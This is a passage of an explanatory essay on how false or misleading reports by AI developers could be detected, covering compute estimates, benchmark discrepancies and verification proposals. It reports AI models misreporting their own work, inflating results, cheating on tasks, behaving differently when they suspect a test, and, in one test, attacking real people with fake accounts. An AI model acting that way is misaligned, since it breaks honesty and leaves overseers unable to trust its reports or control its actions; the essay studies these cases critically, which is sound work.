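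The regulator can ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. A company that registered an algorithm using false documents can lose the registration and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Losing the registration would hurt the company much more than the fine, because its service depends on being registered.

The Hiroshima framework is an international questionnaire that companies, not states, fill in. It covers matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and is based on a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and a second version followed in May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that companies report every year and attest that their answers are true to the best of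 their knowledge. The OECD emphasises that taking part is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

The nearest step towards an international duty is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, without the United States or China. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. If states agree to report training, most will depend on figures from companies, as the mercury ministry depended on figures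 from its smelters.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Companies estimate training compute from either the model or the hardware, and the EU accepts both methods, according to PPC Land.

The first method requires the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model trains on). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the model.

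training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second method multiplies the computation the chips could have done at peak speed by the share they achieved, called the utilisation. Chips run well below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

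training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose the same company used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware estimate is 73 percent higher, but both can be honest. Here is one way to account for the difference.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
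| Estimate from the model | 3.6 |
| Repeated calculations | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | 1.0 |
| Abandoned training runs | 0.4 |
| Estimate from the hardware | 6.2 |

Training software often repeats calculations because it discards intermediate results to save memory. This can raise the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight.

The company may also have guessed the utilisation wrongly. If it was 23 percent instead of 40, the hardware estimate falls to 3.6 × 10²⁵ and the gap disappears. The peak speed could also be wrong, since many chips run about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers. In some models, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, and putting all of them into the first formula makes the result far too high.

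The legal definition settles some of these questions. The AI Act's preamble counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating artificial training data as well as for the main training run, so the first estimate is too low for the EU's purposes. If a company trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the larger model's compute counts too, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). An abandoned run adds nothing to the finished model, so a company could reasonably leave it out.

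The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties allow an error of 30 percent. A company that reports 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is within the margin if the true figure is between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵. Adding the later training brings the total to 4.6 × 10²⁵, which is just within the margin. If the repeated calculations count as well, the total is 5.8 × 10²⁵ and the report is wrong. The margin also means that a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, could really have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

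The choice of method doesn't affect which laws apply to this model, because both estimates are above the EU's threshold and below California's. But if the model were twice as large and the company used twice as many chips, the estimates would be 7.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.24 × 10²⁶, on either side of California's threshold. The company could then avoid SB 53 by choosing the first method and leaving out the later training, although the law counts that training. Choosing the convenient method would be creative accounting, but leaving out training that the company knew it had to count would be falsification.

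An error in one company's compute estimate can also affect another company's duties. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's obligations in the EU if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the first estimate and 2.1 × 10²⁵ by the second.

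### Why safety claims are harder to check

Once a law defines what to count, a training run has one correct compute figure, and two methods of estimating it should both come reasonably close. There is no comparable figure against which to check a claim that a model can't help someone carry out a cyberattack.

AI developers' reports are hard to check partly because the developers choose the tests. Suppose a company runs five tests of hacking ability, and its model beats human experts on two. If the company publishes only the other three results, each is correct but the report is incomplete, and readers have no list of the tests it ran. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but lets them set their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous.

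Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A sperm whale is the same length whoever measures it, but a model's score can rise if testers give it better instructions, software tools, extra training or more attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of computer system in 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

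A company that allows one attempt per system can truthfully report 5 percent, even though a criminal could keep trying. Thorough testing costs money and may produce a result that delays the release, so a company has some reason to test less thoroughly. Its staff may then sincerely believe the low number, like statisticians who guess low because nobody knows the true figure.

Careful wording can hide how little a test showed. A company can truthfully write "We found no evidence that the model can do this" if the model failed all 30 trials, but a model that succeeds almost 10 percent of the time would still fail all 30 about once in 20 such tests. "No significant help to beginners" depends on what counts as significant, who the beginners were and what they could have found online. The company may also have kept training the model after testing it.

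Outsiders can disprove a claim that a model lacks an ability by getting the model to use it once. Confirming the claim is much harder, because failing to elicit the ability may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. IAEA inspectors have a similar problem when they check whether a state has declared all its nuclear material. A successful demonstration doesn't prove that the company lied, because the company can reply that its own tests never revealed the ability. To refute that, outsiders would need the company's internal test results, which embedded evaluators may be able to see but most outsiders can't.

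## Where AI companies' claims have differed from what outsiders found

Outsiders have contradicted AI companies' claims several times since 2025, but no one has shown in any of the cases below that a company knew its statement was false. Most of these disputes arose because the company and the outsiders measured different things or interpreted a rule differently.

### Test scores from models the public didn't get

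LMArena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, and it uses the votes to rate the models. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, but a different version from the one it released had earned that rating.

After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the submitted version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers and used many emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2025). LMArena then ranked the released version, which finished below several older models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark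 rankings* quotes a user who posted that it ranked 32nd.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena's rules did not forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the rating to "an experimental chat version". However, Meta did not tell readers that the model they could download might score differently. This was misleading, and LMArena responded by tightening its rules.

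A similar gap appeared the same month for OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI had announced that o3 could solve 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, got a score of about 10 percent for the released model (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*) and published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

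Luck can't explain the difference. The test had 180 problems in its late 2024 version and 290 in its February 2025 version. If both sets were equally hard, a gap of 15 points would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. One set may have been harder, and the model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, as saying that the public version was a different model and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, which could cause "disparities" in test scores.

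OpenAI's figure may therefore have been correct for the model it had in December. If so, it was not misreporting, but it misled anyone who assumed it described the product available four months later. OpenAI had also commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained this relationship clearly enough. Despite the funding, it published a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

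### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The clearest false number about an AI company concerns the gas turbines that help power a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, run by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes the turbines, had the site photographed from the air and counted 35, more than twice as many as anyone had disclosed. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. SELC then commissioned thermal images, which showed more than 30 turbines running, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*.

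xAI may have started more turbines in the roughly two weeks between the first flight and the thermal images, but it would have had to double the number just after the mayor spoke. The mayor's figure was probably wrong when he gave it, but that doesn't show that xAI falsified it. As with the Greek hospital debts, more than one person had passed on the wrong number. SELC's timeline describes the mayor as speaking for the company, while a press release from SELC (2025) attributes the claim to "local officials". Nobody has shown where the mayor got the figure, or whether the person who supplied it knew it was wrong.

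This case shows that outsiders can measure some of what happens at an AI data centre without the owner's help, much as they measured CFC-11, although it concerns air pollution rather than training compute or safety. Environmental groups have since used the same method elsewhere. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage of a second group of xAI turbines, in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights organisation NAACP has sued xAI, alleging that it runs 27 turbines there without an air permit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*.

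### GPT-5.3-Codex and the wording of a safety framework

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which had been in force for about a month. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models, in case they deceived people or sabotaged safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

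The group compared OpenAI's framework with the safety report the company released alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, so it did not need to test the model.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the new safety report. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

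Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's claim about autonomy also fits poorly with the introduction to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), where the company advertises that the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A model could do that and still fall short of the level of autonomy the framework refers to, but only OpenAI decides what that level is.

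The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct looks closer to creative accounting than to falsification. OpenAI interpreted a loose rule in a way that allowed it to release the model, and did so in the same document that announced the release. But it published that interpretation, which a company trying to hide a breach would probably not have done.

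### Anthropic's fourth incident

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good example of honest error followed by a revision. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test.

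In August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, it found a set that an earlier search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

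The July disclosure was correct but left out a fourth incident. Anthropic blames the omission on its hurry to publish and the number of transcripts. It disclosed the fourth incident itself, so there is little reason to suspect that it had hidden the incident. METR didn't find the incident, but Anthropic might not have found it either if it hadn't had to prepare files for an outsider.

Another dispute involving Anthropic is about timing. In early November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" one of its own risk thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It meets the threshold if its models are improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Days later METR published a report based on deep access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential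 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the report estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. However, METR's range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so "imminently" and "already" both fit the evidence. A company has a lot of freedom to decide when it has reached a threshold if nobody can precisely measure the quantity that defines it.

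### The model OpenAI shelved

Companies also report results that hurt them. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the tasks users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

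The cancelled release is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can produce unfavorable results and that the company sometimes acts on them. The Soviet fisheries ministry, by contrast, overruled the whaling inspectors who tried to enforce the rules. But the cancellation shows only how OpenAI handled one clear failure, and the company may handle a borderline result differently.

The list of known discrepancies also depends on how often outsiders get to test a model, because without a test there is no result to compare with the company's claims. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI.

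### Models that recognise a test

In the older cases, a false figure came from someone who lied, guessed or made a mistake. But an AI developer can report its test results accurately and still mislead itself and others if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it thinks the situation is real, but in only 1 percent when it suspects a test.

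| | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model suspects a test | 96% | 5% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects a test | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Overall misbehaviour | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The developer honestly reports 1.4 percent, and customers get a model that misbehaves seven times as often.

Only the first figure in the table is real; the others are invented. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. Outsiders don't know how test awareness affects the model's behaviour, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

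Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested is connected to a specific choice it makes. Using tools that read the model's internal states, investigators found such a connection in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the test results are unreliable but can't correct them.

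Awareness may not always make a model look better. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

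AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model assumed nothing was real, since the model in this incident was attacking real people while it reasoned that they were simulated. A test can still exaggerate the danger if that assumption makes a model behave worse.

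Even careful organisations with access to the same model can disagree about how to interpret test results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Improved training would be good news, but if the models recognised the evaluation, their results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

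Outside testers face a related problem when a model cheats. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) when it left them out. Using the same data and without inventing anything, a company and an outside tester could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of 24.

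### Write-ups by AI systems

AI systems now also help run experiments and describe the results, which makes them part of the reporting chain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their methods with one published by human researchers that the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, but the model's write-up reported an improvement.

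Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. Training is partly random, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. If a useless method scores 50 on average and typically varies by 1 point, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5, which looks like progress. The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeat runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeat runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

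If a person did this, it would be close to falsification, but Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or just incoherent. The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were, mostly by leaving things out. Epoch could read the transcripts, which, like the Soviet whale passports, preserved what the final report left out. Someone who received only the write-ups would have had a much harder time finding these problems.

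The problem extends beyond these two models. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. The agents that overstated their work missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that opened everything, so the false reports hid real failures. Carnegie Mellon University researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

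Asking a model what it did is also an unreliable check. The Decoder reports that when AISI questioned models about their own cheating on cybersecurity tests, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted.

A company that relies on AI systems to examine its own tests can pass on a false statement in good faith, just as a ministry can when it adds up figures from a smelter's false forms. AI agents carried out Anthropic's first search for incidents, which missed a set of transcripts. In the larger search that followed, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them, so Anthropic's assurance that there were only four serious incidents depends partly on Claude's account of its own actions.

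## Which checks could catch a false AI report

A developer can give false details of a training run it has declared, or leave a run out. Several checks from the older cases would work fairly well on declared training. Undeclared training is harder to find because inspectors have no list of places to look, as was the case with undeclared plutonium.

### Chips, electricity and operators' records

The tags in Soviet humpbacks were good evidence because someone outside the Soviet Union had recorded the species first. Chip purchases could be checked in a similar way, since the seller and the customs office keep their own records of what a developer bought. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for regions that import far more advanced chips than their declared data centres need. This would miss chips that appear in neither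 the import records nor the declarations, just as comparing China's coal supply with its coal use misses coal left out of both figures.

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can check what the operator says those chips did. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, which gives it 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. Its records assign 25 million to declared training and 15 million to answering customers' questions, which leaves 3.2 million unexplained. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, those hours are enough for

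3,200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is too little for a hidden run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But three such quarters add up to 1.4 × 10²⁵, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. Scher and Thiergart call this method compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

The check works only if the records are true. An operator could label secret training as serving customers, and the electricity meter would not reveal the difference, because chips use power for both. If the site's electricity is enough for between 5 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a declared total of 3 × 10²⁵ would look suspicious, but a declaration of 3.6 × 10²⁵ for training and 2.6 × 10²⁵ for customers would pass whatever the true split was. Wasil and colleagues expect coarse energy measurements to catch only large violations.

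### Images of sites and tests of models

Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across, and infrared cameras can detect the heat that chips give off. The thermal images of xAI's turbines in Memphis showed that outsiders can do this kind of monitoring without the owner's consent. An image can reveal an undeclared data centre or a site much larger than its owner admits, but not what the chips are computing.

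Evidence of a training run also disappears quickly. The heat is gone within hours, so someone has to be watching at the time. By contrast, CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, and plutonium residues were still in North Korea's glove boxes years after the plant had run.

A released model is easier to examine, because anyone with access can test it and others can repeat the test. Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and found that it scored far below the figure OpenAI had announced. But testers can learn little about how much compute went into a model, and they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). AISI, however, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

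### Why digit tests have little to work on

Digit tests need many numbers, and AI developers report few. By Cano-Rodríguez's calculation, if 20 developers each reported the compute of five models, the 100 figures would typically fail a first-digit test only if at least about 39 percent of them were fake. Last-digit tests are useless because a figure such as 3.6 × 10²⁵ has only two digits, and the second has been rounded.

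A cluster of figures just below a threshold would be more informative, but developers only have to notify the EU of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the AI Office may never see the figures just below it. A developer can also stay under the limit honestly by stopping a run early, just as a government can stay under a spending limit by postponing a motorway. Raw records, such as thousands of hourly power readings, would give the digit tests more data, though someone who altered the records with software might leave no unusual digit patterns.

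### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for checking AI agreements. It covers training and other work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and assumes that a state may be trying hard to cheat. It proposes six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
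|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the chips' makers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | States would have to build the sensors and the trusted computers |
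| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | States spy on one another | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their errors were independent, together they would miss one in eight. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers and interviews, because staff who are loyal or frightened enough to keep quiet would probably also lie to an inspector.

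Repeating samples of the work is a cheap way to check a declared run. Suppose a developer saves its model at 10,000 points during training, and 5 percent of the stages between them did not happen as declared. If a verifier repeats 50 stages chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false stage is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

The verifier needs only 0.5 percent of the original compute to do this. Nobody yet knows how to reliably recognise code and data that a developer has designed to pass such a test.

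### A neutral data centre

The developer also has to show that the files it hands over are the ones it used. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches.

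Hardware at the developer's site would produce commitments while the model trained. Later the developer would load the files into a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured. The commitments would prove that the files were unchanged. The other side could then run secret tests on them, and only the results would leave the building.

The Soviet practice of "cleaning" the whale data would have failed if each factory ship had sent out a commitment to every whale passport on the day of the kill. Commitments would not have caught a crew that wrote down the wrong species in the first place. A similar method could show that the model being tested is the one the public will get, which LMArena had no way of knowing when it rated Llama 4 Maverick.

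### Which tools are ready

According to Harack and colleagues, states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. New features inside chips would take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Devices outside the chips might take only months to design and build, but no one knows how hard it would be to install them at scale.

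Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think this could soon cover an important part of the world's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

Checks that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable to be an agreement's only check. The whaling case supports Harack and colleagues, since many people knew about the illegal catches and the false reporting still continued for decades.

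### Finding undeclared training

Scher and Thiergart work at MIRI, an institute that believes building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. MIRI wants an international agreement and so has a motive to conclude that one could be verified, but Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods their report proposes need years of research.

One proposal for finding undeclared training is to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could start almost at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, if the host governments agreed. Later, a server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This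 check fails if someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip, so chips would need better protection.

They also propose limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside, enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Like the requirement for separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, this is a rule about equipment, so an inspector could check it without knowing what the operator had done in the past. Someone would still have to make sure that nobody added cables after the inspection.

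Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, starts from the way the IAEA evaluates a state's entire nuclear programme. The agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of its tools and describes three in detail:

- A public database of company announcements, research papers, chip shipments and the like is highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
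- Voluntary reports that go beyond what companies now publish are moderately feasible.
- A compulsory inventory of all the hardware in each data centre has low feasibility, because no international body has the power to demand one.

The inventory would probably be the most valuable. Samples exposed North Korea because they contradicted a specific declaration. Without an inventory, there would be no declaration for an unexpected data centre to contradict. The database might bring together clues that different people hold, but the whaling commission already had many of the clues about Soviet humpback catches and did not pursue them.

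### Embedded evaluators and whaling observers

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside an AI company is close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

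The companies can choose these evaluators more freely than Soviet whalers could choose their Japanese observers. But those observers also came from the whaling industry, while METR has no comparable business to protect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for a recent assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

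METR also saw much more than an observer whom the crew had invited to a cabin for vodka. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held around fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on training compute, test scores and staffing. The assessors at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope, so what they learn depends on how broad a scope the company allows.

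Inside access has already revealed a difference between a public report and a private one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been true, but it left out most of Anthropic's uncertainty about the figure.

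METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The whaling observers did much less to inform the public, since the illegal catches of their first summer became known decades later, through Soviet records.

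METR could lose its access to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies' staff, and works at Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed these ties and that it shares a building with some AI company employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

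METR has nevertheless published things Anthropic might have preferred to keep quiet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic would also attract suspicion if it expelled METR. But the IAEA could declare North Korea in breach of a treaty when it refused access, while a company that ends a voluntary arrangement breaks no such rule.

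### The confidentiality objection

Companies and governments often have legitimate reasons to keep secret the figures that would expose a false report. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish.

The dispute over METR's November report shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public learned METR's main conclusions and knew that material had been redacted, but could not check the reasoning. In March, by contrast, METR (2026) listed only five redactions in its review of another Anthropic report and judged that publishing those passages would not have told the public much more about the risk.

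A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version. The company refused on 4 December 2026, and White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

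Byrne's answer works well for trade secrets. IMF staff have read bank files in a reading room without taking copies, and tax inspectors routinely see confidential accounts. It works less well between rival states, because the secrets are meant to be kept from the inspector's own government.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology can make agreement harder. Records that show whether a training run was legal may also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips or when a laboratory runs its experiments, and future AI systems may extract more from the stored data. A state that fears such exposure will hand over less. The other side then has more doubts and demands more access, which increases the first state's fear.

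Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley recommends systems that separate the answer to "was this run legal?" from everything else, and that let the inspected side check what inspectors have kept. The neutral data centre is an attempt at this, but nobody has shown that such a system can resist a hostile state.

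### Insiders

In the older cases, documents and witnesses from inside the reporting chain provided the best evidence of intent, but they usually became available late. Dmitriy Tormosov's hidden whale passports helped to correct the catch record only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Graciela Bevacqua lost her job at Argentina's statistics institute years before a court convicted the officials who had taken over the institute.

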